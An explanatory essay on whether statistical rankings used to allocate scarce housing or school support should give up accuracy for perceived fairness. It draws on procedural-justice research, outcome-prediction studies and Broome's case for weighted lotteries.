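# Should AI trade accuracy for perceived fairness when it ranks people for scarce help?

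## How a ranking decides who gets scarce help, and what fairness of procedure means

An allocation rule is a procedure that uses information about applicants to decide who receives a scarce good. Waiting lists, caseworkers' judgement and lotteries are all allocation rules. Public agencies increasingly use ranking, in which a questionnaire or statistical model gives each applicant a score and help goes to the applicants with the highest scores until it runs out. Agencies rank homeless people for housing and school pupils for extra support. The United States and Canada require homelessness services to run a coordinated system of access, assessment, prioritisation and matching. Before that, services often went to whoever came first, according to *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024).

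Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and only 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them already occupied (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025, *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*). As a simpler example, suppose 80 eligible households apply for a city's 20 supported-housing places, each a subsidised flat with regular visits from a caseworker. The number of applicants is n, and the number of places, or capacity, is k. Whatever rule the city adopts, 60 households go without.

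### From data to a refusal letter

The city first chooses what its model should predict, such as whether a household will be homeless a year from now. Analysts fit the model to records of earlier applicants, including their income, health, past shelter stays and what later happened to them. The model assigns each of the 80 households a number, a script sorts the numbers, and officials work down the list to a cut-off at the twentieth household. Those twenty households get an offer, and the other sixty get a refusal, with or without reasons. Johnston and colleagues report that agencies in Los Angeles deliberately keep parts of the process from clients to protect them, manage their expectations or stop them from gaming it.

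Scores usually differ only slightly from one applicant to the next, but at the cut-off the chance of a place drops from certainty to zero. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, give a formula for applicants sorted into ranked groups when there are k places. If a group and all the groups above it fit within capacity, each member's chance is 1. If capacity runs out partway through a group of m people, with a people ranked above them, each member's chance is (k − a)/m. Everyone further down has a chance of 0. So if there are 20 places and 14 households outrank a group of 12 with the same score, six places remain for the 12 and each has a one-in-two chance. The formula assumes that officials treat tied applicants equally, so a ranking with coarse scores already includes a small lottery, unless someone breaks the ties on other grounds. With finer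 scores there are no ties, and household 20 gets a flat while household 21 does not, perhaps because of a difference in the third decimal place.

Officials and applicants can also judge the size of the same gap differently. Moon and Guha took shelter counts from a large North American city and supposed that it housed families before single adults, with places for 5 per cent of the shelter population. Refugees, who were more often in families, had a 5.5 per cent chance of housing, compared with 4.4 per cent for everyone else. A planner would see a gap of about one percentage point, but to a single man in the shelter it may look as though refugees' chances are about 25 per cent higher than his. Moon and Guha derive the second reading from the arithmetic and did not survey anyone in a shelter, but it plausibly explains how a rule that seems mild to a planner could cause resentment.

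### Three things a score can predict

All of this assumes that the city has already chosen what the score should predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses notation from statistics that makes this choice explicit. Let Y be the outcome the city cares about, here whether a household has a stable home after a year. Each household has two possible outcomes: Y(0) if it gets no place and Y(1) if it gets one. A score can predict risk without help, which depends only on Y(0); likely success with help, which depends only on Y(1); or benefit from help, which is Y(1) − Y(0).

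Three invented households show how much these differ. Household A is a man who has slept rough for years and has a serious addiction. Household B is a mother with two children who has left a violent partner. Household C is a couple who lost their flat after one of them was made redundant and who have relatives nearby.

| Household | Chance of a stable home without a place | Chance with a place | Risk without help | Benefit from help |
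|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 35% | 95% | 30 points |
| B | 30% | 85% | 70% | 55 points |
| C | 75% | 95% | 25% | 20 points |

The order is A, B, C when ranked by risk, B, A, C by benefit, and C, B, A by likely success. If one place is left, a different household gets it under each target. Assuming every figure in the table is exactly right, the city can expect 1.1 of the three households to have a stable home in a year with no place to give. That number rises to 1.4 if A gets the place, 1.65 if B does, and 1.3 if C does.

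A perfect model therefore does not settle who should get the flat. Its output is correct only as a forecast of the target the city picked, and a rejected household can accept the forecast but still object to the target. Allocation accuracy, meaning how closely the chosen people match those the city would choose if it knew everyone's true need or benefit, also depends on the city's choice of target. So does expected benefit, the total good that an allocation is predicted to do, measured in whatever units the programme uses. A city that counts stable homes will favour B, but a city that thinks a home matters more for A, because his life without one is so much worse, can weight the units accordingly and may choose differently.

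Risk and benefit are both defensible targets. Ranking by risk fits a common intuition about need, as Liu and colleagues grant, and records from before the programme existed are enough to fit the model. Ranking by benefit does the most good per place, but nobody can observe the benefit directly, because a household either gets a flat or does not, and the other outcome stays hypothetical. Estimating the difference takes a randomised trial, or strong assumptions about why some people got help in the past and others did not. Ranking by likely success is harder to justify. It makes a programme's results look good, but the programme gets credit for homes that people like C would mostly have found anyway.

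A city that ranks people by risk can miss some who would gain more from help. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared choosing by risk with choosing by benefit in five randomised trials, including cash grants to very poor families in India, a job-training scheme and smaller school classes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, high-risk people gained more on average, but much of the variation in benefit was unrelated to risk. Choosing by benefit did substantially better when the researchers gave the model a partial view of the outcomes in advance, so that it could estimate benefits well. In most of the trials, the information actually available was not enough for that. Choosing by benefit is therefore better in principle, but a city often lacks the data to do it.

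Past decisions about who got help can further distort what a model learns to predict. Old records mix households that got a place with households that did not. If the city used to house families like B, the records show such families doing well, and a model fitted to those records will rate the next such family as low-risk. In other cases, the recorded outcome is a substitute for the one that matters. Liu and colleagues give the example of American health programmes that try to find the sickest patients by predicting future medical costs, because costs are in the billing records. A sick patient who seldom gets treatment costs little, and so can score low.

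### What makes a procedure fair

Procedural fairness is the fairness of how a decision is made, regardless of who gains by it. Research on it began in the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied how people react to different ways of settling disputes. They distinguished process control, which is a party's control over the presentation of evidence and argument, from decision control, which is control over the result. In a bargain, the parties keep both. In an adversarial trial, they give up decision control but still present their own case, and most of the American students in Thibaut and Walker's studies picked this as the fairest arrangement. An applicant for a flat in the invented city has no decision control, and has process control only to the extent that a form allows.

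People will go to some trouble to get process control. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced quick, non-binding arbitration for small car-accident claims, expecting it to reduce the load on its courts. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reports that private settlements instead fell from 92 to 45 per cent of cases, hearings increased, and cases took longer. Litigants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or keeping costs down.

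Gerald Leventhal's 1980 list of six criteria suits a housing queue better because he wrote it for allocating resources, not settling disputes. *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) defines the criteria. Consistency means treating people similarly and doing so over time, and a model that applies one formula to all 80 households does well on it. Bias suppression means preventing favouritism and other outside influence. A formula has no personal ties, but skewed records can still bias its results. Accuracy, or decision quality, is the ranking's main selling point, subject to the points above about targets. Correctability means that people have real opportunities to get a wrong decision corrected. Representation means that the people affected take part in the process. Ethicality means meeting general standards of fairness and morality, which the intake interview itself can strain. The interview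 for VI-SPDAT, a widely used American housing questionnaire, takes about an hour and covers stigmatised parts of a person's history.

These criteria can conflict. Tyler's example is sentencing, where a judge who fits the punishment to the offender will give different sentences for the same crime. People also don't give the criteria equal weight. Four earlier studies had found that consistency mattered most. But when Tyler interviewed 652 Chicago residents about recent dealings with the police or the courts, seven things made an independent difference to whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly, and consistency wasn't one of them. The seven included the authorities' honesty, their effort to be fair, the chance to state one's case and the chance to correct errors. One possible reason is that a person stopped by the police seldom sees how officers treat anyone else. If so, housing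 applicants may hardly be able to notice a ranking's consistency, which is its best procedural feature, because they seldom see each other's files either.

Thibaut and Walker had supposed that people want a say because it improves their chances. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that procedure also matters to people because they read their treatment as evidence of where they stand in the group. People therefore pay attention to whether the authority is neutral, trustworthy and respectful. On this view, a refusal can be accurate and consistent and still leave a family feeling that it does not count for much.

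### Being fair and seeming fair

Most of this research measures perceived procedural fairness, which is how fair people judge a procedure to be. A procedure can seem more or less fair than it is. A coin toss, for example, is about as fair as a procedure can be. But *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* (2025) found, in 11 experiments with 5,925 participants, that losers rated the toss less fair when their opponent had flipped the coin than when they had flipped it themselves.

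The opposite error is more troubling, because an authority can produce it on purpose. MacCoun describes a case where the lawyers on both sides had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff seemed likely to refuse it unless a court heard her first. So the judge put on his robe and staged a hearing just for her, with the public seats empty. She testified from the witness stand and then accepted the settlement, though nothing she said could have changed its terms. Perhaps she still got something she valued. But a city could also give its 60 rejected households courteous hearings that never move anyone up the list, and surveys might well show an improvement in perceived fairness.

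Legitimacy has a similar double meaning. In the sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if the people under it believe it has the right to decide and comply for that reason. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it really has that right, or if its use of power is justified, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes both, along with an intermediate view from the political theorist David Beetham, who considers power legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's own beliefs. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the sociological sense when it argues that greater accuracy alone cannot solve the legitimacy problems of automated agencies. This claim concerns what the public will recognise as rightful, so it could be true of a city whose ranking is entirely justified.

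### Why the anger of rejected applicants is hard to interpret

If the 60 households call the ranking unfair, that is weaker evidence against it than it may seem, because they might have said the same of any rule that left them out. People tend to judge a procedure fairer when they gain by it, which is called the outcome favourability effect. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) states, as a hypothesis to test, that people who get a favourable result from an algorithm will think it fairer than people who get an unfavourable one.

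The complaints may still be justified, even if disappointment prompted them. Tyler expected people with poor outcomes to look harder for bias, inconsistency and dishonesty, and people who look harder may find real faults. The 20 households with new flats have little reason to check. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples and found that the quality of the procedure typically made more difference to people's reactions when the outcome was bad. If that carries over to housing, a better procedure would most affect how the 60 refused households react.

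The informative comparison is between people rejected under one rule and people rejected under another. Capacity fixes the number rejected at 60 under any rule, so disappointment at losing should affect both groups about equally. Outside an experiment, the comparison is still imperfect because the groups differ: a ranking by risk rejects people like C, while a random draw rejects a cross-section of applicants.

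Whether people say they accept a decision is also a poor guide to what they will do. MacCoun reports a survey of Californians' encounters with legal authorities in which trust in the authorities' motives predicted acceptance of the outcome fairly well (a standardised coefficient of 0.46, where 0 means no relation) but barely predicted compliance (0.12).

### The trade in question

Suppose help would raise the chance of a stable home by an average of 45 percentage points for the 20 households with the highest predicted benefit, and by 25 points for 20 households drawn at random. Using the ranking would then produce nine additional stable homes, compared with five from the draw. If the draw would make the other 60 households more willing to accept the result, would that justify four fewer stable homes? Would it justify one fewer? More generally, how much loss of expected benefit, if any, does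 greater acceptance justify?

The answer depends partly on why acceptance matters. It may matter for its effects, since people who trust the system might keep applying, answer the questionnaire honestly and bring fewer disputes. Those effects belong in the expected benefit, and once the city has counted them, there may be no loss left to justify. On that view, it makes little difference whether the procedure is fairer or only seems so, at least until people find out. But if acceptance matters because the city owes applicants a fair procedure, the appearance of fairness alone is worthless and arguably harmful, since it quiets people who have a real complaint.

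The city has four main options. It can follow the ranking, on the grounds that each departure from it takes a place from someone who would have gained more. It can draw lots for some or all of the places, so that people with similar claims have similar chances. It can keep the ranking but explain each decision and make it contestable, meaning a rejected household has a practical way to challenge the result and get it changed. Or it can stop ranking individuals and either rely on broad published categories or focus on creating more places.

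## The case for following the ranking, and how much a ranking is worth

The number of flats is fixed, so the city can give one to a lower-ranked household only by withholding one from a higher-ranked household. Housing Household C, the couple, instead of Household B, the mother with two children, reduces the expected number of stable homes by about a third of a home. In the earlier example, replacing the whole ranking with a draw resulted in four fewer stable homes. If the predictions of benefit are right, no random draw can do better on average than working down the list.

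The people who lose out when officials depart from the ranking are hard to identify. They get the same refusal letter as everyone else, and because a place only improves the odds, nobody can tell even a year later which of the refused households would have kept a home with one. The man ranked 21st knows how close he came and may well complain, but a mother who loses in a draw doesn't know that the ranking would have put her fourth, so she has nothing in particular to complain about. Officials who judge a rule by the complaints it attracts will therefore tend to underestimate the harm of departing from the ranking.

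Defenders of ranking can also appeal to fairness, since a formula is consistent and has no favourites.

This argument doesn't depend on believing that only total benefit counts. In *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) sorted the rules for sharing out things like organs and vaccines into four families: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, maximising total benefit, and rewarding social usefulness. They thought no single principle was enough, so they combined several into a system that favours younger patients and those with a better prognosis. They kept lotteries for choosing between patients with roughly equal claims, but found them unacceptable as a general rule because they give someone who stands to gain four months the same chance as someone who stands to gain forty years. A city that gives extra weight to the worst-off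 can object to lotteries for the same reason, provided it builds that weight into the score.

### What better matching might gain

One of the few estimates of what outcome predictions could achieve comes from homelessness services. *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes* (Kube, Das and Fowler, 2023) used records of 10,043 households that entered an American city's homelessness system over 166 weeks. Each household had received emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing (up to two years of help with rent) or prevention (short-term help for people about to lose a home). A statistical model estimated each household's chance of asking for help again within two years with each service open to it.

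For each week, a program then searched for the assignment with the fewest predicted returns. It minimised the sum of p_ij × x_ij over all households and services, where p_ij is household i's chance of returning after service j, and x_ij is 1 if household i gets service j and 0 if not. Every household had to get exactly one service, and no service could take more households than it had actually taken that week.

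The model predicted 2,855 returns under the actual placements, close to the 2,765 that occurred. Under the optimised placements it predicted 2,611, which is 244 (8.5 per cent) fewer. About 35 per cent of households moved to a service with a lower predicted risk of return, but 21 per cent moved to one with a higher risk. Capping the increase in any household's risk at five points reduced the total gain only slightly.

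The figure of 244 is probably optimistic, because the same model chose the placements and then scored them. An optimiser tends to pick placements whose risk the model happens to underestimate. The original placements weren't random either, so the model may mistake differences between households for effects of the services. *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (Kube, Das and Fowler, 2019) had estimated a 27 per cent fall, with a third of households worse off, but it used a smaller dataset and did not restrict prevention to eligible households. The estimate shrank by two-thirds after revisions like these, so it is a weak basis for promising a particular number of homes. The study's setting also differs slightly from the city's, because every household in the study got some service, whereas 60 of the city's 80 get nothing.

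### What a ranking adds to a random draw

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derived a formula that separates the contribution of the ranking from what the places would achieve anyway. Let α be the share of applicants who get a place, μ the average benefit of a place, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how much it varies between applicants. Let γ be the correlation between predicted and actual benefit, so that the model explains a share γ² of the variation. If benefits follow a bell curve and fewer than half the applicants get a place, the average gain per applicant is

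αμ + γσφ(z)

where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share α of the population above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. The first term, αμ, is what a random draw would achieve, and the second is what the ranking adds. The second term is zero if the model cannot tell applicants apart, or if everyone would benefit equally.

With 20 places for 80 households, α is 0.25 and the ranking adds 1.27 × γσ per place. Suppose a place raises the chance of a stable home by 25 percentage points on average, as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A draw then produces five extra stable homes, and the ranking adds the following to those five.

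| Share of variation in benefit that the model explains | Homes the ranking adds to the draw's five |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 |
| 9% | 1.5 |
| 36% | 3.1 |
| 100% | 5.1 |

The earlier example assumed an advantage of four homes, which on these figures would require a model that explains about 62 per cent of the variation. Perdomo notes that simple predictors of how people's lives turn out typically explain at least a single-digit percentage, and benefit is harder to predict than outcomes. If σ is about right, a real city might therefore gain only one or two homes by ranking.

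Perdomo mainly asked whether to spend money on better predictions or on more places. An extra place goes to the next household on the list, whose expected benefit is μ + γσz, or about 29 points if the model explains 9 per cent of the variation. Raising that share to 16 per cent would add half a home across the 20 places, and two more flats would add slightly more. When places are very scarce, the gain from a small increase in access is roughly γ/α times the gain from an equal increase in γ, so more access looks better the scarcer places are.

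But equal steps can have very different costs. If 2 per cent of applicants get a place, raising that to 3 per cent means making the programme 50 per cent larger. Perdomo leaves the planner to work out what each step costs.

The result is a good reason to buy flats before buying a better model, but not a reason to draw lots for the flats the city already has. The same formula implies that a given model adds more per place as places become scarcer. It adds 1.27 × γσ when a quarter of applicants get a place, 2.06 × γσ when 5 per cent do and 2.67 × γσ when 1 per cent do. An official with 20 flats to give out this month usually can't order more, so the only relevant comparison is between ways of choosing who gets them.

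### Wisconsin's accurate ranking

All of this assumes that the model predicts benefit. Most public systems predict risk, and an accurate ranking by risk may do little good. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines a system that the state launched in 2012 to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The system used over 40 pieces of information, including test scores and family income, and labelled about 11 per cent of pupils high-risk. The labels sorted pupils well. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, as did 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk.

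The researchers tested whether the labels helped anyone by comparing pupils just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils had almost identical scores, so a jump in the graduation rate at the line would be an effect of the label and whatever help followed. The estimated jump was 5 percentage points in favour of the high-risk label, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12, which is consistent with either a large benefit or none.

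The help may be at fault rather than the ranking. According to Liu and colleagues, the state never prescribed what schools should do about a high-risk score and did not systematically record how schools responded.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and median local income, and tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Of the 11 per cent of pupils that each model rated most at risk, 61 per cent of the full model's group graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of the school-based model's group. They concluded that targeting by school would do just as much good, since tutoring that raises a pupil's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points can do so in either group.

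This conclusion assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate. If it mainly works for pupils who would otherwise fail to finish, the full model is clearly better, because its roughly 4,400 picks include about 1,700 such pupils, compared with about 1,400 for the school-based model. But the school-based picks had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that pupils closer to meeting the bar for graduation may respond more to help, which would favor the school-based model. Nobody had measured which group of pupils benefits more from the help.

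Wisconsin also shows a limit to the argument from consistency, because the formula gave the same score to pupils with the same answers but different scores to pupils who were equally likely to drop out. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80 per cent, White pupils had predicted chances of graduating of around 35 per cent and non-White pupils closer to 60 per cent. A school working down the statewide list would therefore have reached the White pupils first.

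### When group averages are enough

School data did so well in Wisconsin because dropouts are concentrated in a few schools. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce a tenth of them. In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) turned this observation into a general model. A planner can pay for predictions and treat the individuals with the lowest predicted welfare, or send help to the worst-off units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, and rely on local staff to skip most of the people there who are doing well.

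Predicting individual need works better than targeting whole units, such as school districts, only if inequality between units is low and the budget is large. When units differ a great deal, almost everyone in the poorest ones needs help, so helping everyone there wastes little, while prediction uses money that could have gone to help. A small budget favours targeting units even more, because it covers only the poorest ones. Shirali and colleagues illustrated this with eight school districts around Los Angeles, using household income as a stand-in for welfare and assuming that prediction took 20 per cent of the budget. Targeting districts worked better there, but targeting individuals worked better in Utah, where districts are much more alike.

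Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, objected that staff who know whom to skip are already targeting individuals, and that the model does not capture the cost of delivering help in different places. They examined door-to-door visits to prevent evictions in and around St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. Even there, high-risk buildings were scattered widely enough for individual predictions to matter. They assumed that a visit cuts the risk of eviction by 30 per cent. With a budget that would cover every building in three neighbourhoods of St. Louis County, individual targeting would prevent an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 if whole neighbourhoods were visited.

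The two results are compatible because evictions in St. Louis are rare and dispersed, while Wisconsin's dropouts are clustered. The city with 80 applicants looks more like St. Louis in this respect. Its applicants have already filled in a form, so scoring them takes little extra work, and the city couldn't house every resident of a neighbourhood instead.

### The case against ranking individuals at all

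Some critics think better data would not fix these systems. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) considered systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and use the prediction to make a decision about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential systems to examine closely, including tools for pre-trial detention and for predicting school dropout.

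Wang and colleagues found the same seven problems throughout. A good forecast may not lead to a good decision, because it doesn't show what an intervention would change. What the model predicts often differs from what officials care about. The people it scores may differ from the people in its training data, and social outcomes are hard to predict. Accuracy can differ between groups in ways that technical adjustments don't fix. People have few ways to contest a score, and some will learn to game it. Wang and colleagues argue that redesign does not easily remove these problems, so developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

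That is a reasonable demand, and Wisconsin's system would have had trouble meeting it. But the argument is stronger for detention than for housing, because a court that won't use a forecast to justify detention can let the person go home, while a city that won't rank its applicants still has to refuse 60 of them.

Moon and Guha do not reject prioritisation, but they attribute some of its effects to the structure of the rule, however good or bad the predictions are. They compare two rules, strict priority and weighted shares. Strict priority, the rule in their shelter example, serves every applicant in one category before anyone in the next. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed share s of the k places, so each of its m members has a chance of sk/m of getting a place, up to a maximum of 1.

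Suppose the 80 applicants are 30 families and 50 single adults, and there are 20 places. Strict priority for families gives each family a 67 per cent chance of a place and single adults none. If families get 70 per cent of the places instead, 14 places go to families and 6 to single adults, so each family has a 47 per cent chance and each single adult has a 12 per cent chance.

Moon and Guha show that under strict priority, the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as places become scarce. With 40 flats, every family gets one and so do ten single adults, so a family's chance is five times as high as a single adult's. With 32 flats it is 25 times as high, and with 31 it is 50 times. With 30, single adults have no chance. Under the weighted shares, the ratio stays at 3.9 whether the city has 40 flats or 10.

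The ratio rises this sharply only if one of the groups has few or no members in the top category. Otherwise it levels off once there are only enough places for that category. In Moon and Guha's shelter data, both refugees and non-refugees included families, so refugees' relative advantage was never extreme, and a 70–30 split roughly halved it, to 13 per cent.

A ratio is also a poor measure of how much harm a rule does. Going from 32 places to 31 doubled the ratio, but the only change was that one more single adult went without a flat. Applicants may still judge a rule by its ratio, so the ratio matters for whether they accept the rule, but reducing it lowers the expected benefit. If a place raises a family's chance of a stable home by 50 percentage points and a single adult's by 30, then giving six places to single adults instead of families means 1.2 fewer stable homes on average.

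### Every alternative also selects

The best reply to the critics is that the city will choose 20 households somehow, and the other ways of choosing also have faults, which are often harder to see. First come, first served favours people who are well-off, well-informed and able to travel quickly, as Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel observed, even though it looks neutral. School-based targeting in Wisconsin would pass over struggling pupils in good schools. About a tenth of the pupils in the test fell outside its high-risk group even though the full model put their chance of graduating on time below 90 per cent. Sorting people into broad published categories also ranks them, but with fewer ranks.

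Caseworkers also select who gets help. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, studied homelessness services in St. Louis before 2014, when no explicit formula determined who got what. They trained decision trees, at most four levels deep, to predict the caseworkers' choices. If one household got transitional housing and another didn't, the tree ranked the first above the second about 87 per cent of the time. One of its rules picked out households headed by men who earned less than about $670 a month and were either under 23 or had called the hotline before. No agency had published such a rule, so an applicant could hardly have objected to it.

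The same study also gives a reason not to follow a formula rigidly. When caseworkers departed from the simple rules to give a household more intensive help, that household stood to gain more than one picked at random would have. Caseworkers evidently knew things that the rules left out, and a city that removes their discretion may lose that knowledge. Giving caseworkers scores and letting them decide is a compromise, but not a neutral one. In an experiment, Kube (2022) found that risk predictions can change whom people choose to help.

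A formula does leave a record. Because Wisconsin had kept its scores and shared them, Perdomo and colleagues could discover that the scores put White pupils ahead of equally at-risk non-White pupils. Finding a similar pattern in the unwritten habits of several hundred school counsellors would have been much harder. The record helps only if the agency shares it, and many agencies don't.

The reply rebuts the view that a city can avoid selecting people, but it doesn't show that ranking is the most accurate way to select them. That needs separate evidence for each programme.

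### Measuring benefit near the cut-off

Few cities would consider housing the 80th household ahead of the first. Realistic compromises move places among households near the cut-off, so the difference in benefit between those households matters most. If households ranked 15th to 20th would gain 30 percentage points each and those ranked 21st to 26th would gain 29, swapping the two groups loses 0.06 of a home in total. If the figures are 45 and 20, it loses 1.5 homes. A city can't use the scores to tell which case it faces, because the accuracy of the scores is in question.

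Wisconsin's comparison at the line is useful, but it tests only whether help works for pupils at that score. A city also needs to know whether help works better for people with higher scores. To find out, it needs to compare outcomes for similar people with and without help at several points on the scale.

Federal law requires American states to predict which unemployed people will stay out of work longest and use the predictions to decide who gets extra job-search help. In the 1990s, Kentucky gave claimants whole-number scores from 1 to 20, and when there weren't enough places for everyone with the same score, it chose among them at random. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective Than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2003) compared the people chosen with those left out. Those chosen spent about two fewer weeks on benefits, partly because some stopped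 claiming when they learned they would have to attend. But the study found no evidence that people with higher scores gained more. A ranking like that could predict unemployment very well, and choosing people at random might still do as much good.

A single city will struggle to repeat the exercise. If it drew lots for its 20 flats among the 40 households nearest the cut-off, the estimated benefit of a flat would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. The estimated difference in benefit between the upper and lower halves of that group would have twice that margin. Even with nearly 1,900 pupils close to its cut-off, Wisconsin could not distinguish a five-point effect from no effect. The city would have to pool results with other cities, or over many years, to learn whether its 15th household stands to gain more than its 25th.

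## The case for drawing lots

If a city cannot tell whether the household it ranks 15th would gain more than the one it ranks 25th, it loses little by drawing lots between them. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), the philosopher John Broome asked when fairness requires a random choice. He argued in a 1990 essay, "Fairness", that a draw can be the fairer rule even when officials know how strong everyone's case is.

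### Broome's theory of claims

Broome starts by separating claims, which are duties owed to the candidate himself, from other reasons to help him. Giving the last flat to Household A, the man who has slept rough for years, might save a local hospital money. That is a reason to house him, but the city doesn't owe him the hospital's savings, so he would have no grievance if it ignored that reason. His need gives him a claim if the city owes help to people in his position. Rights and debts of gratitude can also give people claims. But not every need gives someone a claim on everyone who could meet it. Piller (2017), in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the example of a cook who needs an onion. She may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped before, but on hardly anyone else.

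Broome holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) illustrates this with a debtor, Romeo, who owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40. Paying them 10 and 30 is fair, because each gets half of what Romeo owes him. On Broome's theory, paying them 5 and 15 would be just as fair, and so would paying them nothing, because fairness concerns only how well each claim is met relative to the others. Broome thinks Romeo should pay as much as he can, but for reasons other than fairness, whereas Wintein and Heilmann count that duty as part of fairness.

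A city can't divide a flat between two households. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, lists shelter and medical care among the standard examples of indivisible goods. If two households have equal claims to one flat, the city can treat them perfectly equally only by leaving it empty. Broome accepts that this would be fair, but the benefit of housing someone will usually outweigh the unfairness of housing only one. The city can then reduce the unfairness by giving each household the same chance of getting the flat, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. A draw is less fair than leaving the flat empty, but fairer than giving it to one household without one.

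The argument so far covers only equal claims. Broome finds it implausible that a household's fair chance should drop from 50 per cent to zero because it is very slightly less needy than the other. He adds that if the smallest difference in claims ruled out a draw, the fairness of drawing lots would count for almost nothing, and fairness matters more than that. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better odds. This directly challenges the cut-off, which leaves household 21 with no chance.

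A household's chance of getting a single flat is the strength of its claim divided by the combined strength of all the households' claims. If its claim is twice as strong as that of its only rival, it has a two-thirds chance. For the three invented households from earlier, the chances depend on what makes a claim strong.

| Household | Chance if claims follow risk without help | Chance if claims follow benefit from help |
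|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 29% |
| B | 37% | 52% |
| C | 13% | 19% |

Broome's theory does not settle which column is right. In Piller's medical example, a young patient has a stronger claim than an old patient if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if their claim is to treatment when they are ill. Likewise, if every eligible household simply has a claim to housing, A, B and C should each get a one-in-three chance.

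Drawing lots does less good on average. Giving the flat to B adds 0.55 of a stable home, compared with 0.41 for the draw weighted by benefit and 0.35 for an equal draw. Broome doesn't think fairness always justifies this loss. In *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998), he discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. A city could therefore accept his whole theory and still follow its ranking.

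### Should a weak claim ever win?

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries sometimes let trivial claims win. Suppose one patient needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery gives the second patient roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine. Hooker saw no reason to take even that risk, and thought it completely fair to give the medicine to the patient with the stronger claim.

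The social theorist Jon Elster had already raised a similar objection with less extreme numbers in *Taming Chance* (1987). He imagined ten kidneys for twenty patients. Ten of the patients are old and would each live another five years with a kidney, and the other ten are young and would each live another twenty. A lottery weighted by years gained gives each old patient a one-in-five chance of a kidney and each young patient a four-in-five chance. Since luck could still send most of the kidneys to the old, Elster considered fixing the split in advance at two old patients and eight young ones. That split loses 30 years of life compared with treating all ten young patients. Elster tentatively rejected it because the young patients who went without would find it monstrously unjust.

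Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery in such cases. Suppose two people have worked on a task and one of them can go home early. If their claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, sending home the person with the stronger claim denies a 49 per cent chance to someone who did almost as much work. A draw risks only a slightly unfair result, so it is fairer. If the ratio is 90 to 10, sending home the person with the stronger claim denies the other only a small chance, while a draw might reward someone who did a ninth as much work, so Piller judges the draw less fair. Broome recommended lotteries when claims are "equal or roughly equal".

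That answers Hooker, but Piller admits that deciding which unfairness is worse takes a judgement the theory does not supply. A city therefore can't use the theory alone to work out how close two claims must be to justify a lottery. Wherever the city draws the line, a household just inside the lottery has some chance of help, while one just outside has none. Broome's argument about small differences applies to that line too, although the drop in a household's chance is smaller than at an ordinary cut-off.

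### Measuring claims

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood doubted that anyone could work out the odds a weighted lottery needs. A patient who will otherwise lose an arm should get better odds than one who will otherwise lose a finger, but nobody can say how much better. They concluded that fairness doesn't require proportional satisfaction, because it can't require the impossible.

Sharadin answers that officials need only the relative strength of claims, which they sometimes know, and that any plausible theory needs the same information to divide money between people with unequal claims. Similarly, people who can't say exactly how confident they are in their beliefs can't follow the rules of probability exactly, but that doesn't refute the rules. Jain, Creel and Wilson propose formal rules for such lotteries in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*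 (2024), and add that allocating by utility or by rights runs into the same difficulty. Piller suggests accepting the imprecision. In a choice between saving one person's arm and another's finger, he would put the arm's fair chance somewhere between 75 and 98 per cent, and could pick a number in that range at random before holding the draw.

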